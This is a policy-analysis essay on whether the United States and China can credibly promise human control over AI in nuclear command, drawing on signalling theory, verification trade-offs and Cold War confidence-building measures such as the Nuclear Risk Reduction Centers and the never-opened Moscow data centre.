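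Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think it 50 per cent likely that people control American launch decisions. Suppose also that Washington is certain to promise human control if it exists, and 80 per cent likely to promise it if it doesn't. Hearing the promise should then raise the Chinese estimate to about 56 per cent (1 ÷ 1.8). That increase is a reason to make the promise, but it is too small to persuade anyone to take missiles off alert.

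*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, examines how a state can persuade a rival that it is trustworthy. In his account, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other's cooperation. Neither side can tell which kind of state it faces. A trustworthy state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, a step an untrustworthy state would hesitate to copy because it would lose too much.

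A step can show that a state is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy state would lose more by taking it. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either kind of state, and the trustworthy state would lose 4 by taking the step while the untrustworthy one would lose 15. The trustworthy state gains 6 overall and takes the step, but the untrustworthy state would lose 5 overall and refuses, so the rival can tell them apart. The rival would learn nothing if both states stood to lose 4, because both would take the step, or if both stood to lose 15, because neither would.

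Kydd's main example of success is the end of the Cold War. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. By contrast, Moscow's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first required no sacrifice, and Russia dropped it in 1993 with little difficulty.

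For human control, giving up launch speed is the closest equivalent to Gorbachev giving up tanks. A government that changed its missiles so that crews needed hours to prepare them would lose a great deal if it relied on machines to launch within minutes, but much less if it had safe submarines and patient leaders. But the United States would also lose the option of launching on warning, even if people make all its launch decisions. An honest government might therefore refuse the change, and its refusal would not show that it had automated anything.

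How much a promise of human control shows also depends on why a state might automate. A firm promise would undermine any effort to frighten a rival with automated launches, so it is fairly good evidence that the state is not trying to do so. It is much weaker evidence that a state has not automated quietly for fear of losing its leaders in a first strike, because such a state would lose nothing by making the promise falsely.

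Kydd's theory is also about motives, while human control depends partly on competence. Gorbachev's cuts showed that he did not want to attack. A similar gesture by the United States could show that it does not want a machine to start a war, but not that American officers would recognise a false alarm or that American software rarely produces one.

### Laws, training and contracts

A government could make its promise harder to break by putting it into domestic rules. The American Congress partly did this in section 1638 of the defence law for fiscal year 2025. Under that section, American policy is that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decision. Repealing it would take a public vote in Congress, whereas a president can drop a sentence from a policy paper without one. But "should" is weaker than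 "must", and the principle covers only carrying out the decision, so software could still supply the warning and the advice.

In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) argued for putting oversight of AI in nuclear command into law. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which did not pass, would have gone further than section 1638 by banning the use of federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Breaking a spending ban is riskier, because auditors track federal spending and officials who misspend it can face penalties. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills in June 2026, one on human responsibility in defence systems and one meant partly to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Frudd reports that Congress had not passed those either.

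Laws also constrain leaders more in some countries than in others. An American president who ignored section 1638 might have to answer to Congress, the press and perhaps his own officers. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no Chinese court or legislature could realistically enforce a similar law against the party's leaders. Even a stricter Chinese law could therefore reassure Americans less than section 1638 reassures China.

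Training rules leave more evidence. If every warning crew has to practise assessing an attack with the software switched off, thousands of people learn to do it and know that it is expected of them. A government that wanted to drop the human check would have to stop the drills, and some of those people would talk. But a rival rarely sees the drills. The skill also fades without practice, so after five years of neglect, an unchanged written rule may be little assurance that crews can still assess an attack themselves.

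A public contract can require equipment that will not send a launch order until two people have acted. Replacing that equipment takes money and years, so this is the most expensive of these commitments to reverse. But a software update can remove the step where a person approves a recommendation without changing the contract. Contracts for nuclear command are also largely secret, so a rival may never see the equipment requirement.

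A rival can thus read American law easily, but Washington could evade it fairly easily too. Good hardware is expensive to undo, though most of it is hidden from rivals. Any such evidence would make a bare promise more credible, especially if all of it were consistent, but it is not always. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd's report does not connect the command with nuclear weapons, and its creation is compatible with keeping people in charge of launches. Still, a Chinese analyst would be right to give a new military command more weight than a minister's remarks on television.

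### The argument over unverified promises

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, had called for nuclear-armed states to promise human control. In War on the Rocks, they later described China's agreement that year as "a valuable first step" and said much work remained. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, likewise treats it as only a starting point. If Washington and Beijing have both said publicly that an officer should be involved, it is easier for them to discuss how many minutes that officer needs to question a warning.

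Some evidence suggests that the promises are becoming a norm. Three allies introduced the phrase about "informing and executing" in 2022. By 2024 it was in the outcome document of an international summit on military AI in South Korea, and Pakistan was among the countries that endorsed the document. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus behind the principle. A norm can also matter inside a government, because an officer who wants to automate a launch decision would have to justify breaking his country's promise.

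It is hard to find a case in which a promise has had this effect. The Soviet leadership turned down a fully automatic Perimeter in the 1980s without having made any such promise. If leaders dislike giving up control anyway, as Peter Singer argues, the promises may only describe what they would have done without them. The promises will face a harder test if AI clearly outperforms people at judging warnings, a possibility that Vaddi and McGuire also discuss. Keeping a person in the loop would then be a real military disadvantage, and promises made before it was one might not last.

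*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) makes the best case against relying on these promises. It argues that they create "a false sense of security" because there is no simple way to verify them, and because errors can spread through a command system whether or not a person makes the final decision. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association similarly calls the human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

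Saltini and Pan would replace the rule with a target, as regulators of civil nuclear power have done. American regulators used to prescribe safety features for reactors. By 1986 they had instead set a goal of fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of running a reactor. Nuclear-armed states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year. Engineers would estimate that risk by following each possible fault through the safeguards that might stop it.

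An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of a numerical limit on risk. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that an AI model falsely reports an attack. The backup systems miss the error one time in a thousand, the officers who check it miss it one time in a hundred, and leaders who believe the warning launch one time in twenty. Multiplying these gives a one in 20 million risk of a mistaken launch each year, which is below the limit of one in 10 million. Now suppose the backup uses the same training data as the model and misses the error one time in fifty. The risk rises to one in a million, ten times the limit, even though the human checks have not changed.

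Quantifying the risk of an accidental launch is clearly a better way for a government to examine its own system than asking whether a person is present, but it may be worse as a promise to a rival. At the usual 95 per cent standard, seventy years without an accidental launch can rule out only a risk above about 4 per cent a year. A figure as small as one in ten million would come almost entirely from a model, which the rival could not check without seeing the system. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

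There is little sign that American or Chinese planners have relaxed because of the 2024 statement, so the warning about false comfort applies more to legislators and the public. They may hear that a human is in the loop and stop asking about the software that supplies that person's information. A more specific promise would make them harder to mislead. Governments could promise, for instance, that an officer will check every machine-generated warning against a sensor the machine does not use. A rival could not verify this any better than the existing promises, but it would cover the step where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were caught.

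## Why states hide the systems they would need to show

Letting a rival inspect a system would help it verify promises about that system, but would also expose the system's weaknesses. If Chinese officers could read the software in an American command post and watch its crew at work, they would have far better evidence of human control than any joint statement could give. They would also learn how to attack the post or deceive its sensors, so the United States would probably refuse even if it had nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and think it is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

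Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both gain by agreeing to build fewer. When they fail to agree, the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could end that fear by admitting enough inspectors, and they set out to explain why it doesn't.

### The room for a deal

In their model, one state might secretly build weapons, and the other can monitor it, attack it or build weapons in reply. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given short period. Inspections raise τ above what spies and satellites can achieve alone. If that alone is too little, a deal is possible only if

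τmin ≤ τmax

Here τmin is the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating, and τmax is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

On the right is the expected gain from cheating. A secret effort costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in one period, and G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being caught. On the left, S is the most the deal could pay the inspected state for complying, and the bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light. (The discount factor δ is below 1 because both states value the future less than the present.)

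The limit on the other side, τmax, is the highest τ for which

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the monitoring state could expect from a war or arms race after learning what the inspections reveal. N is what the inspected state could expect from a conflict once it had new weapons, and V is what it could expect if it shut the inspectors out but failed to get the weapons. The leading 1 is the value of the current period, and the right side is everything the two states have to share over time. No bargain can satisfy both states if the value to one of exploiting the inspections and the value to the other of expelling the inspectors add up to more than this total.

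An example with invented numbers shows how these limits can rule out a deal. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the states have 10 to share. Without inspections, a conflict would give the monitoring state 5 and the other state 4. If the other state arms secretly, this lowers its payoff by 0.18 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, after which a conflict would be worth 8 to it. Deterring it then takes at least a 50 per cent chance of detection, and the deal is safe only if W, the monitoring state's payoff from conflict, stays at or below 5.4. If inspectors could detect 60 per cent of cheating while raising W only to 5.1, a deal would be possible. If detecting 50 per cent already raised W to 5.5, no level of inspection would both deter cheating and keep the deal safe.

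In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and it would never require perfect monitoring.

Automated launch would be harder to police than the weapons in Coe and Vaynman's model. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with new weapons will reveal them to bargain from strength. A state that automated launch in secret would have no such reason to reveal it, so inspectors would have to detect the change themselves. They would also have very little time, since a software change can take minutes, while a new missile takes years.

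### Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's best case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could have learned how to reach him. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because Washington was helping his opponents plot against him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with them. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

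Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off between transparency and security. That is probably too strong, because the US government wanted Saddam gone throughout this period and might have gone to war even after a clean inspection report. But they do show that a government can obstruct inspectors for reasons unrelated to what they are looking for. A state that refuses to show its launch software may be trying to keep its leaders' whereabouts secret.

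The case also casts doubt on the popular remedy of having a neutral body inspect a state and report only whether it is complying. The UN inspectorate was supposed to be neutral, but American intelligence infiltrated it.

### One setting apart

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they will learn more about things the agreement doesn't cover when the technology is widely used.

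Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the 24 technologies they survey, five have been in the zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement reached in the zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American space shuttle in the ban, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted they would never use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk.

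Vaynman and Volpe leave communications and other supporting technology out of their survey, so applying their argument to nuclear warning and command extends it. For launch software, the difficult distinction is between a program that recommends a launch and one that orders it. These could be the same program with one setting changed, which makes them about as hard to tell apart as any two things in their survey.

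The parts of a nuclear command system differ in how closely they are tied to the rest of the military. The equipment that sends a launch order does one job and is connected to little else. Civilian nuclear plants are similarly separate, and many states have opened them to inspectors partly because visitors learn little there about the armed forces. Warning and communications networks are more closely tied to conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a Washington think tank, described non-nuclear weapons as increasingly entangled with nuclear command and intelligence systems. An inspector of such a network might learn a good deal about how its owner would fight a conventional war.

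Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. They admit that other states would then detect a violation only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for cyberattacks on a power grid, but a rule against automated launches is of little use if states can detect a violation only after a launch.

Secrecy can also delay the start of negotiations. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, argues that a state with a technological lead keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but this secrecy makes it hard to judge who is ahead. By the time the leading state discovers how close its rivals are, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Limits agreed in advance appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its lead will be short. Canfil supports this with a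 formal model, data on such agreements since 1850, and two little-known cases, weather weapons and launch systems on the deep sea floor.

If this is right, Washington might see no reason to limit its warning software while it believed it was ahead. By the time it learned that China had similar software, both armed forces would have trained crews and written plans around their systems. The 2024 promise by Biden and Xi is a partial exception, since they made it before either country was known to have automated a launch decision. But they may have been able to make that promise only because neither country had to show the other anything.

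### What the visitors would learn

Most weapons still work after an enemy has learned about them. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts a tank with alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles by cyberattack, efforts that could fail once the North Koreans understood and fixed the flaw being exploited. Parts of a warning system differ in the same way. A rule that two officers must act together works just as well if the enemy knows about it, but several other secrets lose their value as soon as the enemy learns them.

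The most obvious secrets are the sensors' blind spots. An attacker who knew where coverage was thin, or when a radar was down for repairs, could send missiles through the gap. Maps of communication routes would show which cables, relay stations and aircraft to destroy so that an order never arrived. A government that had revealed its routes might then give local commanders more authority to fire, which would work against the purpose of the inspection.

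Publishing a seemingly harmless figure, such as a false-alarm rate, can reveal a warning system's alarm threshold. In an invented example, a sensor's background readings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one reading in a thousand causes a false alarm. Anyone who knows these figures can use basic statistics to work out that the threshold is about 3.1. A missile whose exhaust adds 4 to the reading would set off the alarm about 82 per cent of the time. If its designers could dim the exhaust so that it added only 2, the rate would fall to about 14 per cent. A real warning system has many sensors and takes many readings, so an attacker would gain less than this, but would still have a target for how dim to make the exhaust.

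Giving a rival a copy of the AI model in a warning system could help it find inputs that fool the model. The rival could privately test millions of false signals until one hid a real attack or triggered a false warning. The owner could not be sure of having found all such signals first.

Even routine records can be revealing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement to monitor the computers that train AI models, and notes that outage patterns would show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because the same information can bring a military advantage. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying makes a state restrict access, the restrictions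 leave more doubt, and its rival then demands more access.

### Four facts inside one claim

"Humans are in control" bundles together several facts, and each needs its own evidence.

| What a rival might want shown | Evidence that gives little away | What full proof could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No launch order goes out without a person | A demonstration of the equipment that requires a human action | Every route an order could take |
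| That person has enough time to refuse | Timed drills, without the war plans | How fast an attack must be to beat a reply |
| The false-alarm rate is known | One yearly figure for the whole system | The thresholds and errors of each sensor |
| Nothing changes after the inspection | Notice of major changes | The running code and every repair to it |

The human step in a launch order is probably the least dangerous fact for a state to reveal, as long as it demonstrates only the equipment that requires that step. But such a demonstration does not prove that no other equipment can send an order. A visitor to the Soviet General Staff in the late 1980s could have watched officers control every launch and learned nothing about Perimeter, whose rockets could send orders without going through headquarters. To rule out a second route, inspectors would need to map the whole network, which is among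 the most dangerous things a state could show them.

Publishing a yearly count of false alarms for the whole system is also fairly safe. Senators Hart and Goldwater published such a count in 1980, and it probably didn't help Soviet planners. Releasing the logs behind the count would be riskier, because a rival could use them to learn what caused each sensor's false alarms.

The danger of revealing decision time depends on the state's forces. A government that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are destroyed would show its rival how quick an attack has to be if it revealed its decision time. A government with safe submarines would lose less. Much of the American timetable is already public.

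Proof that nothing has changed is the most dangerous to give, but the other three facts mean little without it because the next software update could make them untrue. To provide it, the state would have to let its rival monitor the system continuously or stop updating the software. Continuous monitoring would reveal each repair, which points to a weakness that older equipment may still have. Freezing the software would leave known weaknesses unfixed. Cryptographic methods might reduce this problem by showing that code is unchanged without revealing it.

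Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections threaten a closed state more than an open one, because its rivals know less about it to begin with. That may be one reason for Beijing to be warier than Washington of the same inspection.

### Facts worth showing

Some disclosures benefit the state that makes them. If Washington could convince Moscow that people carefully check American warnings, Russian officers would have less reason to believe a false alarm of their own, and Americans would be safer. West German officials saw a similar benefit in 1967. They worried that inspectors sent at Soviet urging would steal industrial secrets from their country's nuclear plants. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

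Coe and Vaynman address this objection in a footnote. They assume that a state that can reveal something and would gain by it will do so with or without an agreement, so such facts cannot decide whether a deal is possible. This assumes that governments see their own interests clearly, but a government may hide useful facts out of habit, or because it wants its rival to fear its machines.

One account of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that secrecy is partly habit. Soviet leaders decided that their military resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power, and they dropped the objection. The Americans, who had demanded inspections anywhere at any time, realised that they could not accept such visits themselves. They devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing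 the design of permitted ones. The trade-off between verifying the treaty and protecting military secrets had looked severe in 1983, but by 1987 both governments thought it mild enough to sign.

A better reason to doubt that safe facts will achieve much is that the safe version of a fact is often unconvincing. A rival cannot check a published false-alarm rate, for example, without seeing the logs.

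Still, a rival may not need complete proof. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors into reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, and that imperfect monitoring could be enough. How much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

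Under a comparable compromise on human control, a state might let its rival inspect the launch-order equipment but not the sensors or AI models. The rival would then have some evidence that a person must act before a launch, but none about whether the warning that person sees is likely to be true.

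## Shared warning data, notifications and incident channels

A state can reassure a rival about its warning system by reporting events, without letting anyone inspect the system. It can announce a missile test in advance, explain a strange radar reading, or tell the rival's officers what its satellites have detected. These reports reveal much less than access to the sensors or software would. They are confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Washington and Moscow had used such measures for decades before anyone proposed one for AI.

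### Agreements to give notice

The oldest agreement that deals directly with warning systems dates from September 1971. The *Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on measures*, held in the European archive CVCE, requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments also promised to report any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to announce missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The agreement has no end date, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

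This is narrower than a duty to report faults. A test scenario and a failing chip caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The sensors had detected no objects and nobody had interfered with them, so Washington could argue that it did not have to notify Moscow. The same argument would apply if an AI model misread good data.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which gave them a permanent channel for such messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the idea to a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. In 1983 the group proposed centres whose staff would watch day and night for events that might lead to nuclear incidents, and would also discuss nuclear doctrine. The centres that opened only linked the State Department with the Soviet defence ministry and carried the notices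 that other agreements required. Some Americans suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of it, but CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviet delegation had insisted on nuclear matters only.

A further agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1988, gave the centres regular notifications to send. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that earlier agreements had covered only some launches of strategic missiles. The new one required each government to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the date, the launch area and the area of impact.

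Most of what the centres send is dull, which is their main strength. The two sides agree on the format of each notice in advance, so a duty officer can send one without asking a minister. The staff also test the line, with a person at each end, every two hours. Even in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the Americans sent 1,182 notices under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' strategic forces, and received 891. (Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of that treaty, so she is hardly a neutral judge of the centres.)

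The same line can carry unplanned messages. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the link between the two militaries was down at the Pentagon. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow about the alert, adding, "This is not directed at Russia." Gottemoeller and Zhukov count this as a success. The episode shows that the message got through when another channel had failed. It is weaker evidence that the message prevented anything, because the attacks were on television all over the world and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush with an offer of help.

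### The rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected it, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), the rocket's flight looked exactly like that of an American Trident missile, and Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write, a little more cautiously, that he put his strategic forces on high alert and considered for several minutes whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases".

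The eight minutes deserve some doubt. If Russia still followed the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, the briefcases would have sent only a preliminary command, not a launch order, so Yeltsin would have been several decisions away from a launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in 2000 that Russia's satellites helped reassure its leaders that day, but warned that the satellites had deteriorated since. Their article is on the website of the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research group.

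Even on the calmer reading, the alarm should not have happened, because the Norwegians had followed an established procedure and told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry, so the crews operating the warning system did not expect a rocket. The 1988 agreement did not apply, since it covered strategic missiles and this was a scientific rocket.

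Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian risk reduction centre would have delivered the notice to the right people. That seems likely, because the centre was inside the ministry that never received the notice. But the centre would still have had to pass it to the officers on watch, and they to whoever relieved them. A channel works only if somebody receives the message and passes it on quickly enough to the other agencies that need it, which the Norwegians could not control.

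### New Year in Colorado

In September 1998 Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share information on missile launches. The nuclear scholar John Steinbruner thought the agreement addressed a serious problem, although both presidents were politically weak and their officials had barely prepared. In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, he explains that Russia's inherited warning system could not continuously watch every line of attack with even one kind of sensor, while the American system could do so with two. Russian commanders were therefore more likely than American ones to be misled, and Americans would also suffer the consequences.

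Talks on the details broke down in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The year 2000 computer problem revived the idea. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and nobody could be sure how they would behave when 99 became 00. Experts worried that some component of a warning system would fail and falsely report an attack, not that missiles would launch themselves.

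On 13 September 1999 the US and Russian defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, agreed to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reported that the Americans would give Russian observers missile warnings and news of other alarming events, such as airspace violations.

The centre cost $4.5 million and was at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near Cheyenne Mountain, which housed the main American warning centre. Eighteen Russian officers worked at Peterson with Americans between 21 December and 16 January. Each watch crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* describes a room with clusters of computers, a large video display and a red telephone to Russia. If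 the Russian warning system malfunctioned, officers at home could ring their colleagues in Colorado and ask what the American sensors were detecting.

The crews could share seven facts about a launch: its time, starting point and direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. NORAD processed the data first, so the Russians did not get the raw signals from American satellites and radars. Russia refused to feed any electronic warning data into the centre, although it could report by telephone. Some analysts suspected that it wanted to hide from the Americans how far its warning system had decayed.

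Before midnight on New Year's Eve, the crews had detected three Russian Scud missiles fired at Chechnya. The missiles flew less than 500 kilometres, which put them outside the scope of the joint operation.

Steinbruner writes that both sides found the experience very friendly and that the new year brought no major problems. The Pentagon had not expected any. "We really do not worry about Russia," the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told The Washington Times (1999) a few days earlier. The operation showed that the two militaries could set up a shared watch in under four months. Because no alarm sounded, it did not test whether a Russian commander whose screen showed signs of an attack would have believed an answer from the center in Colorado.

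### The schoolhouse in Moscow

Officials wanted to follow the trial with a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, and on 4 June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to create it. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) described a plan to renovate a schoolhouse for $7 million and open the center by June 2001.

The memorandum's text is in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000). Officers of both countries would run the centre together, and this time Russia would contribute data too. Each side would report the launches its system detected, including space launches and any missile from a third country that might threaten or confuse either of them. The information would arrive "near real time, if possible", but in processed form and without saying which sensor had supplied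 it. (The two governments even agreed that neither would display national symbols on the outside wall, where every sign would be in Russian.)

Steinbruner found the planned data too coarse for an emergency. The centre would give a missile's direction only to the nearest degree, and for a missile flying 10,000 kilometres, a difference of one degree moves the point of impact by about 110 kilometres. It would report launches only as "single" or "multiple", without distinguishing two missiles from two hundred. Neither side would say how uncertain its figures were, so Russian officers would find it hard to compare the other side's figures with their own. He concluded that these limits were meant to protect each country's warning system from the other's scrutiny.

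But the centre failed over more ordinary matters, such as taxes and liability. The memorandum did not settle who would pay taxes on imported equipment, and it barred construction until the two governments had agreed who would be liable for damage. By June 2001 the building stood empty on an overgrown lot. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said around then that Russia wanted the United States to pay the taxes and accept liability for the construction. Fox News reported that he hoped to open the centre for testing at the end of 2002. Admiral James Ellis, who then headed STRATCOM, later attributed the delay to cost-sharing and liability, among other issues, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*.

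American and Russian lawyers were still negotiating liability in 2008. A leaked cable, the U.S. Department of State's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records a day of talks in Moscow, with Jamison on the American delegation. The Russians asked what damage the Americans had in mind, and the Americans suggested a drunken visitor wrecking the computers or an accident in the car park. The Russians agreed, subject to approval, that the two governments would not sue each other. They would not extend this protection to American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else.

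The memorandum ran for ten years, to June 2010, and the centre never opened. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, blames disputes over liability and tax. That explanation is correct but incomplete. According to the cable, the two countries had settled the question of liability for a plutonium programme in 2006, so they could solve this kind of problem when they wanted to. The dispute about a car park may have lasted eight years because neither government much minded the delay. Steinbruner points to larger reasons, including the quarrel over American missile defence and the Bush administration's suspicion of anything Clinton had started.

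### What a rival's word is worth during an alarm

If the centre had opened, its most important message would have been that no missile was in the air. Suppose the leaders in the earlier example, who feared their rival's machines, are Russian. They thought a mistaken attack twice as likely as a deliberate one, and an alarm about 75 per cent likely to be real. American officers then report that they have detected no launch. If the Russians trust the officers to admit a mistaken launch but expect them to hide a deliberate one, the report removes their fear of American machines but not of American intentions, and the probability that the alarm is real falls to about 50 per cent.

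Fuller access would help more. If the Russians thought that the Americans could hide only one deliberate attack in ten, the same report would bring the probability down to about 9 per cent. Steinbruner proposed something close to this, with both countries sharing the output of their sensors and the software that interprets it, so that each would learn of every launch at the same moment and with the same precision. The United States would give up the ability to surprise Russia, which he thought a worthwhile exchange.

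He also saw a danger in stopping halfway. Both governments could come to depend on a centre that worked well in peacetime, only for it to fail them in a confrontation, when each would wonder what the other was holding back. He called this "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen". Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, goes further, arguing that extra channels for exchanging warning data in real time are more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. He prefers that both countries keep their forces at low readiness, without revealing their actual alert status.

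The centre could create a new source of false alarms, because either side could read a broken link as a sign of attack. Suppose the line between the two capitals fails by accident one night in a thousand, and an attacker would cut it half the time. If the chance of an attack that night was 0.1 per cent, a dead line raises it to about 33 per cent. A more reliable line would fail less often, but each failure would be more alarming.

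Podvig's objection applies much less to advance notices. A launch notice arrives a day ahead, and its only purpose is to keep an alarm from coming as a surprise, so nobody has to rely on it in the few minutes of a nuclear decision. Live data is more useful when it is right, but also riskier, because leaders would consult it during those minutes.

### Proposals for AI

Most modern proposals adapt these older arrangements. The fullest list is in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a State Department-sponsored study by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian nonprofit. The study drew on interviews with specialists, panel discussions and a table-top exercise in which the players had more confidence in human advisers than in AI tools. It sorts possible measures into four groups: limits on using AI in weapons and command systems,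 shared safety standards, better communication in a crisis, and education. Within these groups, it arranges different versions of each measure on twelve scales by how much effort and international collaboration each version would take.

| Measure | Least effort | Most effort |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about an incident | An ambassador sends a WhatsApp message to a counterpart | Three presidents use a shared hotline |
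| AI emergency teams | One government agency sets up a team | Several countries' teams work together in a crisis |
| Testing standards | An official announces national standards | Many countries agree on standards, with inspections |
| Tracing attacks on AI systems | An official blames a rival | An international body examines the evidence |

The scales do not measure effectiveness, so the right-hand column is not necessarily the better one. For example, a WhatsApp message between two people who know each other might calm a crisis faster than a hotline nobody has used.

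Reporting AI incidents would update the promise of 1971. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that the national teams that already handle computer break-ins and know their foreign counterparts could also handle AI incidents. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on a list of reportable incidents. It should include false alarms caused by a state's own software, which the 1971 promise left out. This is also the hardest entry to accept, because a government would be telling its rival that its warning system had just failed. A short standard form might make it tolerable by giving the time, the kind of system involved and whether any forces had gone on alert, but not the cause. Jiang's proposed hotline for AI incidents would need a similar list.

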